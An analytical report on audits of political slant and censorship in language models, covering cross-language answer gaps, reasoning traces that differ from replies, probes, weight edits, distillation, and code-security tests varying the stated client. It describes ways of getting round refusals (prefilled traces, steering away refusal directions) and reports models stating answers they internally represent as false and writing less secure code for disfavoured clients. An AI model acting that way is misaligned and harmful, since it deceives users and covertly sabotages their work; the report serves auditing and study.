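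Only the third study changed the training data and observed the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on government-scripted articles, on other state-controlled news matched for topic and date, or on general Chinese web text. When asked about China in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted articles had the largest, so the topics alone can't explain the difference. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese. However, the articles were added at the end of pretraining, and late material tends to influence a model more. The experiment shows that scripted news in the training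 data can shift a model's answers, but not how large the shift is in a commercial model.

The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Waight and colleagues translated the replies so that raters couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese reply more favourable to China than its English one 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When a model graded the replies instead, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the pattern held for questions real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

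The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Four models answered questions about each country's government, leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, and some models were slightly more critical in the national language. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people everywhere write favourably about their own country. The pattern also disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead, and remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

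Waight and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. Much of the Turkmen text about Turkmenistan's government comes from media that the government controls, whereas English text includes foreign reporting. No single government has that much control over Spanish-language text.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that repeating the study with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries gave the same pattern. The researchers, who also wrote the *Nature* paper, have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past. The cross-country result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Language also affects answers on many subjects besides China. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical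 Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that it can change how the same models assess the war in Ukraine, and *Clash of Languages* (2026) found shifts across 16 languages and 14 topics.

### Sixty issues in two languages

People usually ask a model to write something rather than to give its view of the Communist Party. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger tested this kind of use with 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. They inserted each issue into 100 templates, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings and in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

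A model grader sorted the texts from "only pro" to "only con". The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Origin | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | -22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | US | -27.8 | -10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
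| DeepSeek-V3 | China | -18.0 | +23.2 | -5.5 | -13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | China | -14.3 | +28.2 | -5.8 | -16.1 |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, wrote more critical than favourable texts about China-related issues. Switching to Chinese made every model more favourable to China, by 17 to 43 points. On US issues, the switch made the American models more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. If all four had learned from much the same Chinese web text, that text alone couldn't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions.

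A favourable text supports the issue, which doesn't always mean supporting the country. For example, the US list includes closer ties between China and Russia against the United States. The study also covers only two models from each country, and Lim and Röttger describe their claims about origin as purely descriptive. Across all issues, they found a somewhat larger average effect for language than for origin (0.066 against 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical results), whereas Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals.

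### Ten questions about Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a political stake in the subject. To pass a question, a model had to answer without evasion or Beijing's standard phrases, and acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name). Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so many importers couldn't adopt this standard unchanged.

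Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o each scored 10 in English and 8 in Chinese, a gap in the direction Waight and colleagues would predict. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored 0 in both. Surprisingly, DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 also did worse in English, by one question each.

Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to promote Beijing's position to foreigners, an idea Ko describes as speculative. The evidence is thin. Of the six Chinese models, three did worse in English, one did better and two scored zero in both languages. DeepSeek Chat's gap comes from four questions that it passed only in Chinese. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 for this gap, but uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases. If language made no difference, there would be a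 one in eight chance that the model passed all four in the same language. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese prompts used traditional characters, as people in Taiwan do, and this may have steered the model towards Taiwanese text. Ko didn't test simplified characters.

The abstract also reports measurable language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but in the results only 12 score differently in the two languages. Ko accessed every model through OpenRouter, and some of Qwen3 Max's responses were error codes, probably from a service-side filter. The benchmark is good evidence that several Chinese models repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan when accessed through OpenRouter, but weak evidence about which language makes them do so more.

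### Forced choices and free text

Many studies of political bias use a questionnaire instead. The most common is the Political Compass Test, in which the model responds to 62 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test then places the model on an economic and a social axis. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a practical way to compare millions of responses, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires.

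But the score probably doesn't predict what a model writes. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which answers flipped when researchers forced models into the multiple-choice format, then changed again with slight rewording or in open-ended settings. One reason is that a forced choice leaves no room for "it depends", so a model that barely leans one way can get the same score as a committed one. Some models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a problem that *Framing the Narrative* (2026) addresses by also collecting free text. And multiple-choice answers don't show which facts a model would leave out of an essay, or where it would put the caveats.

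Translation also makes slant harder to measure, because a different result in another language may come from a change in the model or a change in the questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the official version of the test in each language, but acknowledges that its main design can't separate these two causes.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable models' answers can be when they are forced to take a side. The study tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them international disputes. Every model reversed its stance at least once when a question was paraphrased, and Mistral-7B did so on 11 issues. On disputes between countries with different languages, 36.7 percent of stances reversed when the language of the question changed. For example,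 GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

The questions themselves may have caused some of these reversals. The researchers reversed "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" by asking whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can consistently answer yes to both. Stable answers are more informative because they are harder to attribute to wording. DeepSeek supported Beijing on Tibet and the South China Sea however the researchers phrased the question, though its stance on Xinjiang changed under two of the four methods.

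### One model, several verdicts

Qwen-3's texts on the 30 China-related issues show how much a verdict on its slant can depend on the test. The table shows Lim and Röttger's results with the categories merged. The last row is a calculation that leaves out neutral texts and refusals.

| Qwen-3 on China-related issues | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 12.8% | 39.0% |
| Neutral | 58.4% | 44.9% |
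| Critical | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Favourable, among texts that take a side | 32% | 78% |

Most of the model's English texts are neutral, so an auditor who reads only a few of them will probably call the model neutral. In Chinese, favourable texts outnumber critical ones by more than three to one. An auditor who counts only refusals will find that the model refuses three times as often in Chinese as in English, but rarely in either language.

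The last row imitates a forced choice by splitting Qwen-3's neutral texts in the same proportions as the others. Qwen-3 would then look clearly critical of China in English and strongly favourable in Chinese, and the result would no longer show that most of its English texts were balanced. A real forced-choice test could give a different result. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) ran one on an earlier model, Qwen 2.5, and found a strong preference for China even in English.

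An importing government should test a model on tasks that resemble its intended use. A ministry that wants summaries in Indonesian, for example, should test summaries in Indonesian, because results from English essays or questionnaires may not carry over.

### Tracing a difference to its cause

The best evidence for an effect of training data is a language gap that appears in models from many developers and varies with press freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to favor the government of Turkmenistan, let alone to do so only in Turkmen. This evidence and the retraining experiment make state-controlled text a good explanation for much of the pattern that Waight and colleagues found.

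A gap between one model's answers in two languages is much harder to interpret. *It's the humans, not the data* compared Qwen 2.5 and the French model Mistral 7B before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-training made Qwen's odds of choosing China's side about 25 times higher and cut Mistral's to roughly a tenth of their earlier level. The finished Mistral model was strongly against China in English scenarios and almost even in Chinese ones. Someone who saw only those two results might blame Chinese propaganda for the gap, but post-training did much to create it by shifting the English answers.

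This before-and-after comparison is the clearest behavioural evidence of tuning, and an importer can repeat it whenever a developer publishes both versions. Without the earlier version, the best clue is a position that stays the same across languages and wordings. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. Qwen 2.5 still favoured China when instructed to be neutral. Tuning can produce a slant that nobody intended, since annotators may reward answers that seem normal to them, or the developer may train on another model's replies.

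Many of the differences in the published audits could come from either the training text or the developers' deliberate choices. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the Oversight Board couldn't determine why models protected some leaders from criticism. Llama 4 Maverick may have learned from its training text that insulting the Thai king is a crime, or its developers may have trained it to be cautious about local law. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek Chat's English answers about Taiwan and to the hawkish advice in the CSIS scenarios. An importer can still measure these differences and decide whether they are acceptable, but they don't prove that a foreign government put them there.

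## Evidence from inside the weights

An auditor who only sends questions to a company's service can't tell whether an odd answer comes from the model, a hidden system prompt or a filter. An auditor with the weights can run the model without the service, control how its answers begin, record its internal activations, and alter the weights to see what changes. These methods can show that a model holds facts it does not state in its answers, which counting refusals cannot show.

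### The same model with and without its maker's service

The simplest test is to send the same prompts to a downloaded copy of the model and to the developer's service. If the downloaded copy answers and the service doesn't, the cause is probably a service-side filter or system prompt. If the downloaded copy also censors, and the auditor's harness adds no political instructions, the cause is in the weights.

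Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined DeepSeek-R1 in this way. They first needed prompts that R1 censors for political reasons rather than ordinary safety reasons. An existing set of 1,156 China-related prompts was little help, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 percent of them. They therefore took topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from GPT-4o, Reddit and Twitter. They kept only the questions that R1 censored and that none of three American models flagged as unsafe, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

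R1 openly refused fewer than 3 percent of these. It gave the rest a stock answer praising China or its official position, for example that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". The reasoning trace was empty for both the refusals and the stock answers. The behaviour persisted in the downloaded model, so DeepSeek's chat service can't be its only source.

The 10,030 prompts include only ones that R1 censored, so the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics to measure how often it censors. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The researchers also gave the original prompts to other models.

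| Model | Censored replies to the 10,030 prompts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3, hosted by Microsoft | 13.4% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run locally | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |
| Six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | 0.15–0.30% |

QwQ-32B refused 13 prompts when run locally, but Naseh and colleagues found it much stricter on Alibaba's website. They give no figures for the website, so the size of the difference is unknown. Frank could not use several of the Qwen models hosted by Alibaba because they returned too many errors, which suggests filtering by the service.

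Users can sometimes see a filter remove an answer. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) tested nine hosted models with questions about feminism in China and twice recorded text that appeared on the screen and then vanished. In one case, DeepSeek had searched the web, opened reports about closed accounts and begun to summarise them before the text vanished.

The type of task also matters. R1 summarised and translated 1,965 censored articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects with no sign of the censorship it showed when answering questions. The source texts supplied the facts, and Naseh and colleagues don't report checking the summaries for smaller omissions. Still, an audit made up entirely of questions could mislead a ministry that wants a model only for translation.

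### Reasoning that never reaches the reply

An auditor can also compare a model's reasoning trace with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics, in four cases because DeepSeek's interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the trace contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Most of these topics concerned criticism of the Chinese leadership or calls for collective action. This mismatch did not occur for any of the 20 control topics, which were unrelated to China.

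Qiu and colleagues then tried to identify what was missing. They had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from each trace and treated it as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers were less likely to contain words such as "objective", "government" and "transparency", and more likely to contain "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

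This second comparison is weak because two models working from the same notes will choose different words on any subject, and there is no equivalent word-list result for the control topics. V3 also censors some political answers itself. The 72 missing topics are better evidence, though an answer can discuss a subject without naming it. Because the test ran through DeepSeek's own API, something in the service could have changed the answer after the model wrote its trace. An importer can rule that out by repeating the test on a downloaded copy.

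Naseh and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B that doesn't have this problem. When run locally and asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, the model wrote a trace covering the start of the protests in April 1989, martial law, and the killings of 3 and 4 June. The model clearly had the facts, but later in the trace it described the subject as too sensitive, and it refused to answer.

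An empty reasoning trace can also be informative. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model distilled from R1. In a sample of 300 replies, the trace was empty in 96 percent of refusals. But about two fifths of the empty traces came with an answer, either a short harmless one or a long statement of Beijing's position. An auditor can use empty traces to decide which replies to read first, but not to count cases of censorship.

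Anyone with the weights can also write the first words of the trace and let the model continue. When Naseh and colleagues did this with R1, it went on to reason and answer in 97.86 percent of the 10,030 cases. But developers can train the trace as well as the answer, so the model may have left something out even if nothing in the trace looks suspicious.

### Searching for topics nobody listed

All these tests start from a list of topics somebody already considered sensitive. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues more generally that tests written by people can only check for risks people have already thought of. Rager and colleagues' method instead uses the model to generate the list.

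The auditor asks the model about "a sensitive topic" and writes the beginning of its reply, so that the model continues a numbered list of forbidden subjects. A program removes duplicates, has the model write six requests about each new subject, and then asks it to answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the subject counts as forbidden and becomes the starting point for another list. Testing for refusals is essential because a model can make up forbidden subjects.

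Rager and colleagues first tried the search on Tulu-3-8B, an American model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request to refuse. According to the abstract, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the detailed results add up to 30. Asking Tulu directly what it wouldn't discuss found 28, so the search added little. It helped much more with DeepSeek-R1-70B, where direct questions revealed almost none of the China-related restrictions but the search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and censorship. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions on those subjects.

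According to China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), Rager and Bau's search of the newer DeepSeek-R1-0528 produced a completely different list of refused topics when run in Chinese. An importer would therefore have to run the search in every language its staff use. The method also detects only refusals, so it would find nothing in a model that answers every question with a state narrative. And it can't show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model picked it up by accident.

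### What distilled and compressed copies inherit

All six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 answered nearly every question that R1 censored, which shows that a model's origin is a poor guide to its behaviour. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, left the largest distilled model out of their main experiments because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1.

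This seems to conflict with the search of DeepSeek-R1-70B, the same student, which refused requests in every China-related category that Rager and colleagues compared. But the two studies measured different things. Naseh and colleagues calculated the share of a fixed set of questions that the model censored, while the search looked for refusals and followed them to related subjects, so a few forbidden subjects were enough for a category to show refusals. The student probably answers most ordinary questions about China but still refuses questions on some subjects.

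Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily distillation can pass on censorship. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers added, the model censored 82 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5 percent, and some of the censorship spread to other sensitive topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so an importer that tested only for skill would have missed the censorship.

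Thirty examples are about 3 percent of that training set, far more than the 0.04 percent that Aleph Alpha blamed for the party-line answers of Nvidia's Nemotron. The student was also a Chinese model that may have had the tendency already. The experiment makes it plausible that a model can inherit the tendency from a small amount of data, but it doesn't prove Aleph Alpha's explanation. It also suggests that DeepSeek's own students inherited so little because their training examples were probably nearly all about other subjects.

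Compression can also change the result. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 and a Llama-based student to remove the censorship, and released both as R1-1776. Users often save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit version of the student refused on ten groups of politically sensitive topics where the full-precision version did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed version, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. An importer, including a government that builds a national model on a foreign base, therefore needs to test the exact file it will use.

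### Reading the activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 per layer at each position in the text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from these numbers, such as whether the prompt is politically sensitive.

To train a linear probe, the auditor runs two sets of prompts through the model, one politically sensitive and one not, and saves the activations h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ at one layer. A program chooses a weight for each activation so that the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ is high for the sensitive prompts and low for the others. This doesn't change the model. If the sum also separates prompts that weren't used in training, the model's activations contain information about political sensitivity in a fairly simple form.

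Probes need to be tested on new prompts, as Frank showed. With 48 prompts, probes on all nine models separated sensitive from ordinary questions perfectly. They also separated food from technology perfectly, and still scored 100 percent on Qwen3-8B after Frank shuffled the labels at random. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit any division of only 48 examples. Frank then trained each probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was 94 to 100 percent across eight models, compared with about 50 percent for shuffled labels.

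Those scores are somewhat inflated, because each test used only two to eight prompts and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. With a range of middle layers chosen in advance, accuracy fell from 95 to 79 percent for Zhipu's GLM-4 but changed little for most models.

Even a perfect probe score wouldn't prove that a model censors its answers. The probe scored 99 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. It also distinguished sensitive prompts in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, yet that model refused none of them in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. A model has to distinguish Tiananmen from other subjects to discuss it properly, and the probe can't show what the model does with that distinction.

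Casademunt and colleagues tested whether a model's false answers differ internally from its true ones. They trained probes on 306 pairs of examples, with the same statement appearing once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be false. They then applied the probes to Qwen3's answers on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The probes identified many of the false answers, even though their training had nothing to do with Chinese censorship. This suggests that the model represents these answers as false while giving them.

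The researchers got the same information more easily by showing each model its own answers, presented as another model's, and asking whether they were accurate. This worked almost as well as using GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. The probe did about as well on one of the two Qwen models and somewhat worse on the other. The test left out ambiguous answers, which would give a real auditor the most trouble. But a ministry could try the question-based method without specialist staff and save probes for checking very large numbers of replies.

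### Changing the model and measuring again

A probe shows only a correlation, so to find out whether something inside a model causes censorship, researchers change it and repeat the test. If only the weights differ between two runs and the model censors less in the second, the original weights caused the extra censorship in the first.

The company Interpretic put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, before and after editing the model's weights. On the 113 questions that Interpretic treated as sensitive, a language model judged 98 of the original model's answers to be censored, compared with 4 of the edited model's. Interpretic published the results on 31 October 2026 in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

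A drop that large would be hard to explain by chance. But Interpretic hasn't said which model graded the answers or whether anyone checked the grades by hand. It has published no paper or code, and describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit". Because it distributes the edited model, it gains if the original looks heavily censored and the new version looks clean. Hirundo, which sells fixes for open-weight models and has released a retrained Qwen coder, has the same conflict of interest. No independent replication of Interpretic's figures had appeared by 1 November. Pan and Xu's questions are also public, so the edit may work less well on other questions. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

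Frank's experiments suggest that changing a model's activations can end its refusals without making its replies much more accurate. Frank calculated the average difference between a model's activations on sensitive and ordinary prompts, then removed that difference while the model was answering. This ended the refusals in four models, while removing unrelated differences, such as one for formality, had little effect. In human coding of the replies from three of these models, 17 of 32 were accurate after the change, compared with 15 before, and four were evasive, compared with six. Frank nonetheless concludes that the three models "simply" answer the question once the censorship is gone.

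The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began describing the wrong events. In one reply, it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Of 96 replies, 39 percent were about the wrong event, 20 percent had the wrong date and 1 percent were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing its knowledge of the events together with the signal that they are sensitive, so that removing the signal damages the knowledge. Some of the damage may come from the strength of the intervention, since the 96 replies include tests strong enough to make the text incoherent.

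Such an edit must also be worked out again for each model. The difference that Frank extracted from Qwen3-8B had no useful effect in GLM-4. Within Qwen3-8B, a version based on Tiananmen prompts ended refusals about Tiananmen, but one based on eight topics reduced refusals only from about 24 to 18 percent. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights*, a study of Qwen3.5-9B, similarly describes an off switch that is "sharp but specific" and works only within a certain range of strengths.

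These interventions reveal little about why a model refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal correspond to different patterns of activations, yet steering the model with any of them raised or lowered refusals in nearly the same way. An auditor who switches off political refusals by such a method may therefore have disabled a general tendency to refuse rather than a political mechanism, and the model could then also comply with dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the meaning of these patterns can vary between models and experiments.

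### Why ending refusals may not restore the facts

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". An importer that hopes to repair a model needs to know whether the facts are actually missing or only suppressed. If a filter kept them out of the pretraining data, someone would have to supply them. Repair should be easier if post-training only suppressed them, because, as Ball and Hackemann argue in *Position* (2026), such changes are shallower and further training can undo them.

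Casademunt and colleagues found that much of the knowledge missing from censored answers is still in the weights, at least in the Qwen models they tested. They chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, and had GPT-4.1 mini supply more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. Over ten attempts per question, a smaller Qwen3 model gave 26 percent of these facts. The figure rose to 73 percent after the researchers trained the model on examples of general honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the weights. Simpler methods that only changed the prompt also made much larger models more truthful, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every false answer.

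Retraining on sensitive subjects can introduce new errors. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics to make R1-1776, and Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies when they gave it their 10,030 prompts. They then compared 600 of its answers with those of the original R1, which they had induced to reason before answering. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, preferred the original for accuracy in 58 and 62.5 percent of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The comparison shows that a model can answer every question and still be less reliable than the original, but it doesn't show how often either model was wrong, because the judges only chose the better of two answers. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own technique.

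A simpler reason slant can survive is that it doesn't depend on refusing. Frank had people read two models' replies to 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese. GLM-4 refused 12 percent of the prompts, and the readers judged 88 percent of its replies accurate and none to be propaganda. Qwen2.5-7B refused none, so an edit that removed only refusals would have had nothing to remove, yet the readers found state propaganda in 94 percent of its replies.

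## Coding experiments that change only the stated client

A request for a login page has no political content, so a model has nothing to refuse and no state narrative to repeat. If political training affects such work, it will probably affect the quality, where the user is least likely to notice. Three companies have tested for this by asking models to write the same programs many times, changing only the description of the client, and checking the code for security flaws. All three reported that a Chinese model wrote less secure code for some clients that Beijing opposes. They also sell services to organisations that would worry about such a finding.

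A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading another user's messages. Language models write vulnerable code for all clients. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), models tend to put working features ahead of security, and one only added a comment warning that its own code was highly insecure. A few flawed programs for a Tibetan bank therefore don't show that a model treats that client differently. The experimenter has to generate many programs for each client and show that flaws are more common for one than for another.

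### Three versions of the experiment

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the first of these experiments. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced, and ran the downloaded weights so that no service-side filter could interfere. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and a one-line system prompt telling the model it was a code-generating assistant. It then added phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the prompt. The model did every task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, including one with no client, producing 30,250 responses.

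A model grader then scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike had a person score 85 responses in the same way, and the grader identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the client's identity from the grader. If the code contained the name of a Uyghur organisation, the grader's associations with that name could have affected the score.

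*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, covers newer models. In May 2026, Booz Allen tested Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included writing a program, adding a feature to an existing one, and finding ten flaws that the testers had planted. The technical appendix lists 27 versions of the system prompt, with stated clients including a US federal agency, a Chinese central government agency, a Falun Gong organisation and a local restaurant. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities.

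Booz Allen attributes this shortfall to refusals, but refusals can't explain all of it. Seventy percent of the runs have no score, but even among the tasks that Booz Allen designed to be politically sensitive, the five models refused an average of only 35 percent. Some of the other unscored runs were probably audits, which produce no new program to score.

The third study, from October 2026, used a stricter definition of a flaw that didn't depend on a grader's opinion. Luria (2026) describes the study in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo ran each finished app, attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as exploitable if at least one attack worked.

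Hirundo collected 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It collected another 380 as neutral cases, half with no client named and half for a football fan club. In a smaller test, the prompt asked for secure code, and Hirundo collected 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for the neutral cases.

### Points and percentages

Each company first reports a relative increase, which divides the difference between two rates by the lower one. The difference itself, in percentage points, is usually a much smaller number, and it is more useful to a buyer because it is the number of additional flawed programs per hundred.

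| Study and model | Comparison | Rates | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Vulnerable code: no client, then an industrial control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 points | 43% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Exploitable apps: Chinese, then US defence contractor | 59% and 70% | 11 points | 19% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Apps that leak users' secrets: neutral client, then Hong Kong group | 37% and 47% | 10 points | 28% |
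| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder, asked for secure code | Exploitable apps: neutral client, then US defence contractor | 59% and 74% | 15 points | 27% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | Vulnerability score: no client, then US federal agency | Not published | Unknown | 130% |

CrowdStrike rounds its 43 percent up to "almost 50%". Booz Allen's 130 percent needs more caution because it is the change in an overall vulnerability score, not a share of programs, and Booz Allen gives no starting value. A rise from 0.5 to 1.15 is 130 percent, and so is a rise from 2 to 4.6, though the second would matter far more. The 130 percent figure also can't be compared with Hirundo's results for the same model family. If 59 percent of apps are exploitable to begin with, that share can't rise by 130 percent without passing 100.

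The baseline failure rates matter as much as the differences between clients. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of Qwen3-Coder's apps failed even in the better case, so anyone using its code would need other checks anyway. On Hirundo's figures, the rate of exploitable apps for the Chinese contractor was about five-sixths of the rate for the US contractor.

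Those checks have to include real attacks. The typical flaw in Hirundo's apps was a missing ownership check, where the app confirmed that a user had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an automatic code scanner flagged two of 1,840 apps, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. The result applies to one scanner with one set of rules, but it is a warning to any ministry that relies on scanning to catch such flaws, whoever the client is.

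### How much could be chance

Because a model's output is partly random, two clients will rarely get exactly the same rate of flaws even if the model treats them identically. A significance test estimates the chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if that chance is below 5 percent.

CrowdStrike reports that several phrases made a significant difference but publishes none of the calculations. The Tibet result is easy to check approximately. Each version of the prompt has 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each). With n responses per client and an average rate p across the two, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p(1 − p) × 2/n. Here p is 0.231 and n is 250, which gives about 3.8 points. The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors, and luck would produce a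 gap that large about 3 percent of the time. (This treats all 250 responses as independent, which is a simplification because each task appears five times.)

The Tibet result would be significant if CrowdStrike had tested only one client, but it tested 120 against the same baseline. At the 5 percent level, 120 comparisons produce an average of six false positives when no client has any real effect. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.04 percent. To meet that threshold, code for the Tibetan client would have had to be vulnerable about 33 percent of the time instead of 27.2 percent.

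The false positives would also tend to occur together, because every comparison uses the same baseline. If the "no client" code happened to be unusually secure in that sample, dozens of clients would look worse at once. Allowing for this, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one client would show an increase as large as Tibet's by luck alone.

The finding may still be right. CrowdStrike names Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet as the subjects that led to significantly less secure code, and we wouldn't expect false positives to cluster around subjects that Beijing censors. But it doesn't list which of the 120 comparisons were significant, so outsiders can't check how closely the results match political sensitivity. It also doesn't explain how it handled refusals, which would have left much less code for Falun Gong clients to compare.

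CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle the matter. Its 121 phrases fit a simple design in which 12 general descriptions (including a blank) each appear with nine political endings (including a blank), and 13 named organisations appear alone. If this is the design, each political ending appears in 12 versions of the prompt and has 3,000 responses. With that many responses, even a three-point gap between all the Tibetan clients and all those without a political ending would be hard to attribute to chance. Publishing eight such comparisons, one for each non-blank ending, would be far more convincing than one striking example out of 120.

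Hirundo made far fewer comparisons, but its results are only slightly stronger. In a standard test on the rounded rates, each of its three gaps has a 2 to 3 percent probability of arising by luck. Correcting for only these three comparisons lowers the threshold to 1.7 percent, and none of the gaps meets it. Hirundo could also have reported 12 gaps before it added the instruction to write secure code, because four kinds of client make six pairs and it measured both leaks and exploitability. Its three headline results each compare a different pair of clients.

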